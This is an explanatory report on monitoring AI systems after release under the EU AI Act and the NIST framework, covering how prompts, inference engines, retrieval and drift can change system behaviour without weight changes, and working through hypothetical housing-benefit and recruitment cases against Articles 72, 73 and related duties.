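# Monitoring AI after release under the EU AI Act and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, and whether watching the model reveals changes in the system

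## What can be monitored after an AI system is released

Monitoring after release means measuring an AI system once people have begun to use it for real work. Developers test their products before release, mostly under controlled conditions, and the results don't reliably predict what happens afterward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 contributors, calls this the "evaluation gap". *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US Department of Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines monitoring broadly as any measurement, from incident tracking to field studies, made after a system has gone into at least partial operation.

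The EU AI Act and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework both call for monitoring AI systems after release. The Act is binding law across the EU's member states and puts duties on those who supply AI and those who use it professionally. The NIST framework is voluntary guidance, which organisations can adapt.

Understanding what either instrument can achieve requires distinguishing an AI model from an AI system. An AI model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine what it computes. An AI system is the model together with the software, instructions, tools, data and interface through which people use it. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access. A company could change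 a system repeatedly without changing the model's weights.

### One request through a deployed system

In a hypothetical case, a caseworker in a city housing office asks an AI assistant whether a courier with irregular earnings qualifies for rent support. Before sending the question to the model, the supplier's software adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions about the assistant's role, tone and limits that often includes today's date. The software also searches a store of the city's regulations and adds passages that look relevant, a step called retrieval. It may also let the model use a tool, such as a calculator or the office's income database. The program around the model that supplies instructions, tools, memory and repeated attempts is called the scaffold.

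The assembled text then goes to the serving infrastructure, the hardware and software that run the model and deliver its answers. A router picks a machine, where an inference engine translates the model's arithmetic into chip operations, usually for many customers' requests at once. The model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a filter checks the answer against the supplier's rules. The caseworker reads "probably eligible" and either approves the claim or investigates further. Some weeks later, the family has had its rent paid, fallen into arrears, or won an appeal.

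Every stage of that path can change while the weights stay exactly as they were.

| Part of the path | A change that leaves the weights alone |
|---|---|
| User | The city opens the assistant to applicants, who ask vaguer questions than caseworkers do |
| Instructions | The supplier rewrites the system prompt to get shorter answers |
| Tools and data | An engineer rebuilds the index of regulations, and searches start to return last year's income limits |
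| Serving infrastructure | The hosting company moves to a different inference engine |
| Model | The supplier raises the "temperature", a setting for how much chance enters the choice of each token |
| Output | A stricter filter blocks some correct answers |
| Human decision | Caseworkers stop checking an assistant that has usually been right |
| Outcome | Rents rise, and the same payment no longer keeps a family housed |

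Each row describes a system-level change, meaning a change in the software, instructions, tools, permissions, users or surroundings while the model's weights stay the same. Researchers call the problem in the row on human decisions automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report* defines as the tendency to trust AI outputs without enough scrutiny.

Suppose the supplier puts the same 500 legal questions to the bare model every month and also has reviewers grade a few of the assistant's answers. Both are model-centric monitoring, which relies on a model's outputs or on its scores on capability benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for scoring what a model can do). The monthly test bypasses the system prompt, the store of regulations, the filter and the caseworker, so its score could stay the same while the office works from last year's income limits. The graded answers, however, have passed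 through the whole system, so a reviewer who knows the current limits might notice the error.

Quantisation, a common practice, stores a model's weights at lower numerical precision to save memory and time. It is hard to classify as a change to either the model or the system. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, point out that a quantised model keeps the original's name but behaves differently because the lower precision changes its calculations. Strictly, the weights have changed, but an operator's records may show the same model throughout.

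### How far the surroundings can move the results

Researchers have measured how much changes to instructions and serving infrastructure affect a model's answers.

System prompts change often and by a lot. Anthropic publishes dated system prompts for its Claude assistants. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) compared 12 successive releases of the prompt for the Sonnet line. Anthropic added or removed about 1,300 words on average between releases, and recent prompts are about 3,000 words long. Some of these changes came with new weights, because the line spans several models. The paper compared only the text of the prompts, so it doesn't show whether the edits changed Claude's behavior.

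Even changing the date in a system prompt can alter a model's test results. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) gave nine open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) the same questions under the same settings, changing only the date in the system prompt to cover every day of 2024. On multiple-choice questions, none of which depended on the date, the gap between a model's best and worst date averaged 2.5 percentage points and reached 6. On school mathematics problems, where a model writes out its working and an early mistake can carry through to the answer, the gap averaged almost 8 points and reached 14. These figures compare the extremes of a whole year of runs, so two ordinary days would differ by less. No date was reliably good or bad across models, so an evaluator cannot avoid the effect by choosing a particular date. The team also tested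 OpenAI's GPT-5.1 for a week in December 2025, leaving the system prompt empty, but OpenAI's servers insert the date themselves. Scores on a set of graduate-level science questions varied by up to 4% over the week, while two runs on the same day always agreed.

Serving software has produced larger gaps, though their size varies by model and engine. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five fairly small open-weight models on five popular inference engines and a reference implementation, holding weights, prompts, precision and hardware constant. One model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, solved 78.5% of a set of school mathematics problems on the reference implementation but 61.9% on an engine named Ollama, a gap of 16.6 points. Its scores on the other engines and the reference were within 5 points of each other. For a larger model, Qwen3 30B,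 scores on the same test varied by less than 0.1 points across engines. Part of the variation came from default settings that an operator can correct, and the rest from small numerical differences. The DeepSeek model's vulnerability to prompts designed to defeat its safeguards also varied across engines, by 8.9 points.

The numerical differences come from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds back to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100, but adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. An engine groups additions differently depending on how many requests it is processing together. As LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains, a person can therefore send the same prompt twice and get two different answers because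 other people's requests shared the machine. If two candidate tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and all the text after it may differ. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that swapping one component inside a single engine changed the text on 39 to 55 percent of prompts. Different text is not necessarily worse, and an alarm triggered by any change in wording would go off constantly.

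### Drift and ground truth

An AI system can start making errors after release even if its weights and software stay the same, because its inputs, or how they relate to correct answers, can change. This change is called drift, and it can be gradual or abrupt. Statisticians write the mix of inputs as P(X) and the relation between an input and its correct answer as P(Y | X). Either can shift without the other. In the housing office, P(X) shifts as more couriers and fewer salaried clerks apply. P(Y | X) shifts if a run of appeal rulings slowly changes which of a courier's expenses count against income, so that an application identical to one from last year now has a different correct answer. Researchers call a shift in P(Y | X) concept drift.

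Some apparent drift comes from a fault in the data pipeline. If an update to the application form starts recording every blank income field as zero, the office will seem to have many more applicants with no income. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) treats such corruption as a separate case because it calls for the opposite remedy to real drift. Retraining the model on the new pattern would teach it the error. A detector that monitors only the error rate may be unable to distinguish corruption from real drift.

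Counting errors requires the ground truth, the correct answers to check outputs against, which is often late or expensive to obtain. A hospital that predicts which patients will be doing badly 90 days after discharge has to wait 90 days to check its predictions. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes a common shortcut, using readmission within 30 days as a proxy. This is available two months sooner but measures a slightly different outcome.

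### Five sources of evidence

Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories by purpose, from checking whether a system still works as intended to tracking its large-scale impacts. The evidence comes from a few sources, each recording a different stage between question and outcome.

Repeated benchmark runs record a score for one configuration at one time. Their main advantage is that the questions have known answers, so a fall in the score on unchanged questions is at least a reason to investigate. The date and engine experiments show how much an evaluator must hold constant before attributing a fall of a few points to the model. Old scores often lack the details needed to check this. *Inference for Reasoning Models* reports that, in a survey of machine-learning papers by Pape and colleagues, only about 36% of those that ran language models locally and released no code named the engine.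 *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) argues that anyone who publishes a score should state whether it concerns the model or the assembled system, and should treat the scaffold as part of what is tested if the claim is about a deployed assistant. The housing supplier could follow that advice by sending its 500 questions through the live product, which would also test the prompt, the index and the filter, but not the caseworker.

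Sampling live outputs records what the system tells real users. Reviewers or a second model grade a selection of answers, and software can track simple quantities such as the refusal rate or average length. This covers questions that no benchmark author thought of, but there are no reference answers to grade against. Software can detect a shift in the statistics without knowing the correct answers, but *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) notes that such a shift may have no effect on performance. The statistics can also miss real failures. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025) warns that failures often fall on a small subset of inputs and don't show up in the overall figures, so the assistant could be wrong about most couriers and still look fine on average. Reading people's conversations also intrudes on their privacy, which limits how much a supplier can examine.

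Logs of software and configuration record what was running. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) lists what defines a language-model service at a given moment: model weights, system prompts, decoding settings such as temperature, retrieval, filters, caching and routing. Most operators already monitor speed and error rates, which reveal little about changes to these components. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a hypothetical assistant whose answers get worse during a fortnight in which its owners rebuilt the document index, tightened the filter and edited the system prompt. The dashboards look normal, and the team learns of the problem only as complaints accumulate, when it can no longer tell which change was responsible. Cesarano and Monperrus propose recording the versions of the model, prompt, index, filter and decoding settings with every response, then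 looking for shifts that coincide with a version change. They wrote that, as of April 2026, mainstream serving software did neither. Participants in NIST's workshops complained that logs are scattered across machines and hard to bring together. Even a complete log would show only that something changed, and other evidence would be needed to tell whether the change did harm.

Users and deployers can report behaviour that seems wrong to them, including problems that no one had planned to measure. They may complain to the supplier or add entries to public incident databases, and outsiders may report flaws for a reward. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) distinguishes all of these from the bulk analysis of chat records, because a person who files a report has already judged the behaviour to be a problem. However, the people who report may not be representative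 of everyone affected. One NIST workshop participant expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy, and an applicant whom the housing office wrongly turns down may never learn that an AI system was involved.

Of the five, only outcome measurement records what happened to people, such as claims paid, appeals won and families in arrears. It can detect a change in any row of the table, including the caseworkers who stopped checking. But it is slow and poor at identifying causes. A rise in successful appeals might result from a stale index, a careless office or a new judge, and without the logs there may be no way to tell which.

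No single organisation normally holds all of this information. In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) traced which information each organisation in the supply chain holds. The company that hosts a model can see how much traffic it carries and from which industries, and the developer of an application receives the data on how people use it. Evidence of impacts may have to come from incident reports or surveys of the people affected. One firm may fill several of these roles, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. In the housing case, the roles would be split among at least three parties. The hosting company would know that it had switched engines, the supplier would know that it had rewritten the prompt, and the city would know which families had appealed.

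## The EU AI Act's monitoring duties for high-risk systems

The AI Act assigns monitoring mainly to two parties in the housing case, the supplier and the city. The supplier is a "provider" under the Act because it developed the assistant and offers it under its own name. The city is a "deployer", an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. The company that hosts the model is normally neither, so it would have no monitoring duty of its own even if it switched inference engines.

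These duties apply only to high-risk systems, which include those built for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples. The housing assistant would probably qualify too, because the list includes systems that help public authorities decide who is eligible for essential benefits. The duties also cover AI that works as a safety component of Annex I products, such as medical devices, lifts and toys, if the product needs an outside assessment before sale. A provider can argue that an Annex III system poses no significant risk, but it must document its reasoning before release and register the system in an EU database. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties.

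### The four paragraphs of Article 72

The Act defines post-market monitoring as all the activities by which a provider collects and reviews experience from the use of systems it has released, so as to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. The definition appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act. Article 72 requires providers to carry out this monitoring. The European Commission's *Article 72* page gives the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which incorporates the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

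Article 72(1) requires the provider to set up and document a monitoring system proportionate to the technology and its risks. Software that marks spelling tests needs less monitoring than a surgical robot, but providers have to judge how much less, because the article does not specify a minimum sample, an interval between checks or a list of metrics.

The main duty is in paragraph 2, which requires the provider to "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, so waiting for complaints would not be enough. The Act defines performance as the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose, which includes the context and conditions of use that the provider has specified. A bare model's score on 500 legal questions is therefore only indirect evidence of performance under the Act. The provider has to find out whether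 the assistant helps a housing office to decide claims correctly.

The data "may be provided by deployers" or may come from other sources. This wording allows a provider to rely on its customers' data but doesn't oblige customers to hand any over. If the software runs on a customer's own machines, the provider could have a duty to analyse data it cannot get, unless the sales contract gives it a right of access.

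The monitoring data must allow the provider to evaluate the system's "continuous compliance" with Chapter III, Section 2 (Articles 8 to 15). These articles set the requirements that a high-risk system must meet before it goes on sale, which cover risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, instructions for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Model-centric monitoring covers only some of them. Graded outputs can show whether the system still reaches the accuracy that Article 15 requires the provider to declare in its instructions, but they reveal little about human oversight. Article 14 requires a design that helps people stay aware of automation bias. To learn whether that design works, a provider would have to find out what caseworkers do with the system's answers.

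Even that might not expose a breach, because a system's design may still comply when the office staff using it have stopped checking. The Act treats inattentive staff mainly as the deployer's responsibility. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

A provider must also analyse, "where relevant", how its system interacts with other AI systems. Article 72 doesn't define "relevant" or specify how a provider would learn of an interaction that a customer set up.

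Police and other law-enforcement deployers do not have to give a system's maker sensitive operational data, meaning data about preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings. The maker of a police face-matching system may therefore learn less about the system's failures than the maker of a hiring tool. Police who use biometric identification on recorded footage do have to document each use and send annual reports to the market surveillance and data protection authorities, but they can leave sensitive operational data out of those reports too.

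Article 72(3) requires a written monitoring plan as part of the system's technical documentation. Article 11 requires that documentation before release, so a provider has to decide what to monitor before it has seen the system in use. Regulators can ask for the plan, but Article 72 gives deployers no right to it, so a city using the system may not know which problems its provider is looking for.

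Paragraph 4 is meant to prevent duplicate work. Makers of medical devices, for example, already run monitoring systems under device law, and they may add the AI Act's elements to those systems if the level of protection is equivalent. Financial institutions have the same option for the Annex III uses that concern access to essential services, such as credit scoring. The paragraph still calls for providers that choose this option to use the Commission's template for the monitoring plan, although the template has become voluntary and may not exist before September 2027.

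### From logs to corrections

Several articles of the Act help evidence of problems reach the provider, starting with Article 12, which requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and must support monitoring by both the provider and the deployer. Article 12 lists specific items to record only for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end of each use and the database searched. Cesarano and Monperrus propose logging which version of the prompt, index or filter produced an answer, but nothing expressly requires the maker of a housing assistant to do so. A regulator could argue that a log without those versions can't be used to detect a substantial modification and so falls short of Article 12, but the article's wording doesn't settle the question.

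Providers must keep the logs under their control under Article 19, and deployers must do the same under Article 26. The provider will mostly hold the logs for a cloud service, while the deployer will mostly hold them for software on its own premises. Each must keep its logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's intended purpose calls for it, though data protection law can change the period. Six months is enough for a hospital that checks its predictions after 90 days, but an employer may need a year or more to find out whether a hiring tool helped it choose well, and by then the logs may have been deleted.

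Deployers must also monitor the system's operation "on the basis of the instructions for use", so the quality of their monitoring depends on what the provider wrote. If the instructions require the city to compare a sample of answers with the current regulations each month, the city has to do so. If they only require it to report malfunctions, a stale index might never count as one, since the system would still produce fluent and confident answers.

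A deployer's reporting duties depend on how serious the problem is. It reports ordinary observations to the provider "where relevant" and "in accordance with Article 72". That cross-reference is circular, because Article 72 provides only that deployers "may" supply data. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator for products on sale) without undue delay, and stop using the system. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

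Some deployers believe that monitoring is the vendor's responsibility. A practitioner writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described repeated gaps in the evidence that deployers of Annex III systems keep, and attributed them to this belief. The EU has since postponed the duties, which gives those deployers more time to correct the mistake.

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks before release and afterwards evaluate any others that its post-market monitoring reveals. If it has reason to think that the system no longer conforms to the Act, Article 20 requires it to immediately bring the system back into conformity, or withdraw, disable or recall it. It must also tell its distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system presents a risk, the provider must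 investigate the causes, together with the deployer who reported the problem, and inform the authorities.

The hosting company is involved only through a contract. Under Article 25(4), a provider and any firm that supplies a model, tool, service or component for its high-risk system must agree in writing what information, technical access and help the supplier will give. A careful housing supplier would use the agreement to require notice before any change of inference engine. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The Digital Omnibus made breaches of Article 25(4) punishable by a fine.

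### Serious incidents

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authority of the member state where they happened. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

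The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives the time limits for reporting an incident. A provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. After a death, the limit is 10 days, and suspicion of a causal link is enough to require a report. The limit is two days for disruption of critical infrastructure and for a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts can file an incomplete report and finish it later.

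The time limits start when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of an incident. The mention of the deployer probably refers to one that cannot reach the provider and has to report in its place. On another reading, a provider could lose days of its reporting time because the deployer knew of an incident and didn't tell it.

After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. If the investigation would alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, the provider must tell the authorities first. This rule is particularly useful for system-level changes, because an engineer who rebuilds an index or restores an old prompt to see whether a fault goes away may destroy the only copy of the configuration that caused it. The authority must notify the Commission immediately and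 has seven days from the report to take appropriate measures.

For medical devices, and for Annex III systems whose providers already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU law, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights. If one company supplies both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system built on it, the company reports most incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models.

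A slow decline in quality may never count as a serious incident. If the housing assistant's accuracy falls from 94% to 88% and nobody can identify a family that lost its home or its legal rights as a result, the provider has no serious incident to report. It might still have to correct the system under Article 20, but Article 73 would not require it to tell any outsider about the decline.

The Commission was due to publish guidance on these reports by 2 August 2025 and released a draft on 26 September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the draft clarifies what makes an incident serious, who must do what, and how Article 73 fits with reporting duties in other laws. Comments closed on 7 November 2025. The final version had not appeared by around the end of July 2026, days before Article 73 began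 to apply, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. By then only a few member states had notified the Commission of the single contact point that each must name, and several had yet to appoint an authority.

### When a change requires a new assessment

Before release, a high-risk system goes through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the requirements of Section 2. For most Annex III uses, including recruitment, the provider carries out the check itself. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", so the definition of that term is the Act's main test for changes after release.

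A substantial modification is a change to an AI system after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with Section 2 or alter the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it. Because the definition doesn't mention weights, a new prompt, tool or retrieval index could qualify. Retraining the model might not qualify if the provider had planned for it. Article 43 confirms this for systems that keep learning after release, where changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count.

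The definition has two weaknesses as a trigger for monitoring. First, someone has to know that a change has affected compliance before they can call it substantial, and monitoring is supposed to find that out. A supplier that swaps inference engines and assumes this has no effect will not run the tests that might show otherwise. The assumption would sometimes be right, since experiments by Pape and colleagues showed that the effect depends heavily on the model. Second, the definition requires a change *to the system*. It doesn't easily cover drift in the people who apply or in the law that determines the correct answer, however much that drift reduces accuracy.

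Under Article 25, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties, including monitoring under Article 72. The original provider is no longer the provider of that system, but it must still cooperate by supplying sufficient technical documentation, describing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing.

Certain deployers have a further duty that comes closer to monitoring the conditions in which a system is used. Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. Before first using the system, they must describe how and how often they will use it, which groups of people it is likely to affect, what harm might follow, who will oversee it and what they will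 do if things go wrong. If a deployer considers that any of this has changed, it must update the assessment. In the housing case, opening the assistant to applicants would change the groups affected and probably the oversight, so the city would have to revise its assessment even though the supplier had changed nothing. But this depends on the city noticing the change, since Article 27 sets no date for a review.

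The Commission has drafted a template for fundamental rights impact assessments. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that it follows the structure of Article 27 and comes with a notice explaining who must assess and when. Comments are open until 15 January 2027. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it and notify the market surveillance authority of the results. The duty to carry out the assessments applies from 2 December 2027.

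### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

Most of the rules described so far were to apply from August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. The European Union explained in the preamble that the technical standards, the national authorities and the arrangements for assessing conformity were all behind schedule.

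| Rules | Date before the amendment | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3 (classification, requirements, duties of providers and deployers) for Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| The same sections for Annex I products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Articles 72 and 73 for Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 72 and 73 for Annex I products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
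| Template for the monitoring plan | 2 February 2026, binding | 2 September 2027, voluntary |

Article 72 was not postponed. It belongs to Chapter IX, and the amended Article 113 delays only parts of Chapter III, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* also reports. On artificialintelligenceact.eu, the *Article 73* page dates incident reporting from 2 August 2026, while the *Article 26* page shows the two later dates for deployers. For Annex I products, the amendment brought monitoring forward by a year, because the old Article 113 had delayed every obligation connected with them and the new one doesn't. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists Articles 72 and 73 as in force for those products.

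Article 72 will have very little practical effect before December 2027, though, because the EU has postponed the rules it depends on. These are the rules that classify a system as high-risk, in Section 1 of Chapter III, and the requirements whose "continuous compliance" a provider must evaluate, in Section 2. The EU has also postponed the logging duties and the deployer's duty to monitor. A provider that applied Article 72 literally today would be checking its system against requirements that do not yet bind it.

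Article 111(2) removes most of the remaining coverage. The Act applies to high-risk systems released before the Chapter III date only if their design changes significantly after that date. Under the preamble, a provider may keep selling units of the same type and model without new obligations as long as the design stays the same. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay outside Articles 72 and 73 indefinitely, while an identical rival released a month later would be covered from its first day. The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, so the housing assistant would then be covered.

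This makes the meaning of "significant changes in their designs" important. A recital of the original Act treats the phrase as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. Suppliers edit system prompts constantly, so if rewriting a prompt counts, most cloud software will come under the Act within weeks of the deadline. Many older tools could stay out for years if only a new model or a new purpose counts. The Commission is preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on post-market monitoring, according to a list available through IPEX, a platform on which EU parliaments share documents.

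The change to the template is smaller but affects every provider. The Commission was supposed to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan, with a list of required elements, but now has to issue guidance with a voluntary template. The preamble presents this as a benefit because providers can design monitoring to suit their own organisations. The law firm Steptoe points out that they must still maintain a monitoring system and a plan. However, the plans will be harder to compare. A binding list could have required every plan to cover changes in prompts, tools and users. Without one, a provider can write a plan around a monthly benchmark and defend it as proportionate. The guidance is due only three months before the Annex III rules take effect, which leaves providers little time to rebuild an inadequate plan.

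Harmonised standards might fill part of the gap. European standards bodies write these technical specifications at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the corresponding legal requirements. They matter for monitoring because Section 2 is abstract. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and consistent performance throughout the lifecycle, but does not specify how to measure either. In August 2026 White & Case described many of the standards and guidelines as still in development. The Omnibus requires the Commission to request more standards, to help firms that must comply with both the AI Act and product-safety law. Until the standards are ready, a provider has no agreed measure of how far performance can fall before a system stops complying.

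The Omnibus also changed which products Article 72 covers. It moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, which lists products governed mainly by their own sector laws. The Commission must now add requirements reflecting Articles 72 and 73 to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. For products that remain in Section A, such as medical devices, the Commission can limit many of the Act's requirements where sector law offers at least equal protection. It cannot limit Articles 72 or 26. But if it lifts some of the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 for a product, the provider will have fewer requirements to check through monitoring.

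### A recruitment tool whose surroundings change

Suppose a software firm releases a tool in January 2028 that ranks applications for shop manager jobs, and a private retail chain buys it. The firm tested the tool on applicants with several years' experience in European shops, and the tool's instructions describe using it for such applicants. The tool runs on the firm's servers.

That spring the chain starts recruiting through a charity that finds work for refugees. Many of the new applicants have run shops, but in countries whose employers and qualifications rarely appear in the training data. The tool ranks these applicants low. In the autumn the chain connects a chatbot that interviews every applicant and writes a half-page profile, which the ranking tool reads instead of the CV. The ranking model's weights stay the same throughout.

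Article 26(4) is the duty most closely related to the change in applicants. A deployer that controls the input data must ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. The chain has some control over the data because it decides where to advertise. But the provision suits a factory choosing which sensor readings to feed into a system better than an employer receiving applications. Although the refugees' CVs are clearly relevant to the job, they differ from the data on which the firm trained and tested its tool. The chain knows only what it can read about that data in the instructions, and it cannot fix the mismatch by turning the applicants away.

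The chain must also monitor the tool on the basis of the instructions. If the instructions require comparing how often different groups reach an interview, the chain should notice a problem within a few months. If they don't, Article 26 sets no other standard for this monitoring. The software firm must monitor performance under Article 72, and its logs might show that one customer's scores have dropped, but the drop could equally mean that weaker candidates are applying. There is no outcome data for rejected applicants, who matter most here, because nobody finds out how they would have run a shop.

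Testing for ethnic bias requires knowing the applicants' ethnic origin, which EU law protects as a special category of personal data. The Digital Omnibus gave deployers of high-risk systems a legal basis for using such data to detect bias, under strict conditions and only when no alternative would work, but it did not require them to test for it. One of the conditions forbids passing the data to other parties. The chain could therefore discover that the tool disadvantages refugees from a particular country and report this to the software firm, but it could not send the firm the records needed to reproduce the finding.

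If the rankings amount to unlawful discrimination, they are a serious incident, because they breach an obligation that protects fundamental rights. The 15 days begin only when somebody becomes aware of it. An applicant might be the first to suspect discrimination. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them, so a rejected applicant would at least know that software had been involved. The change in applicants is not a substantial modification, because nobody changed the system. The chain also has no impact assessment to update, because Article 27 doesn't cover a private retailer that hires its own staff. A city council using the same tool in the same way would have to revise its assessment.

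The software firm must analyse interactions with other AI systems where relevant, and the chatbot is clearly relevant because it now writes everything that the ranking tool reads. The Act's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse also includes interaction with other AI systems, so the firm should have considered this possibility in its risk management before release. But the firm may not know that the chatbot exists. The chain's duty to inform its provider applies only "where relevant", and the chain might regard the connection as just an office software matter. A vigilant provider could detect the change from the logs, where the inputs suddenly become uniform in length and style.

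The answer again depends on the instructions for use. If they require original CVs, the chain has broken its duty to follow them, and that should be easy to establish afterwards. But the duty to suspend a risky system applies when use *in accordance with the instructions* may create a risk. That wording does not cover a deployer that has departed from the instructions, even though its applicants may be in more danger.

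Connecting the chatbot could also count as a substantial modification, because the software firm didn't plan for it and it may affect accuracy. If it does count, the chain becomes the provider of the combined system and needs a new conformity assessment and its own monitoring plan. If the chatbot is just another source of input and the ranking tool itself is unchanged, the chain remains a deployer. The definition supports either reading. The chain is best placed to decide which applies, but it has a strong financial reason to prefer remaining a deployer.

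Who monitors the chatbot depends on the purpose its maker sold it for. If the maker offers it for interviewing job candidates, it is a high-risk system, and the maker has its own duties as a provider under Article 72. Two providers would then each have to analyse the interaction, possibly without knowing about each other. If the chain has adapted a general assistant to conduct interviews, it has changed the assistant's intended purpose and becomes the provider under Article 25. The chatbot's maker can refuse to help the chain if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

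Some months later, the maker of that general assistant might update its model, and the profiles might become shorter and leave out employment history. The maker has no duty under Article 72, because it does not provide a high-risk system, and the software firm has no contract with the maker. The chain would therefore have to notice the change itself, though its recruiters may no longer read the profiles.

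## The EU AI Act's monitoring duties for general-purpose models

Thousands of other products might run on the same model as the general assistant in the recruitment case. The Act has a second set of duties that apply to such models themselves, because the high-risk rules depend on a system's intended purpose and a general-purpose model has no single purpose. The same model can summarise a job interview, write software or answer a question about nerve agents. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes these models as the foundation for many AI systems, so a dangerous ability in one model can turn up in every product built on it. Lawmakers added the general-purpose rules late in the negotiations, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026).

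A drawback of attaching duties to the model is that its developer might never hear about changes that others make around it. How much the developer has to monitor beyond its own model depends mostly on a code of practice that the Act only outlines.

### The models covered and the four duties in Article 55

Steptoe explains that the AI Office normally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. Every provider of such a model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

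The monitoring duties apply only to models that pose systemic risk. The Act uses this term for large-scale risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and can spread through the many products built on a model. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the lower threshold. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

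artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* dates the duties of these providers from 2 August 2025. Article 55(1) has four parts:

- (a) evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, in which evaluators try to make it misbehave
- (b) assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the model's development, release or use
- (c) keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, without undue delay
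- (d) protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

Parts (b) and (c) of the article indirectly require a provider to monitor its model, since it can't assess the risks of the model's use without finding out how people use it. The article doesn't use the term "post-market monitoring", which the Act defines only for AI systems.

### How far the Code of Practice binds

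Article 55 lets providers choose how to comply. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way. The Commission appointed these independent experts to lead the drafting. The code's Safety and Security chapter contains ten commitments, divided into numbered measures.

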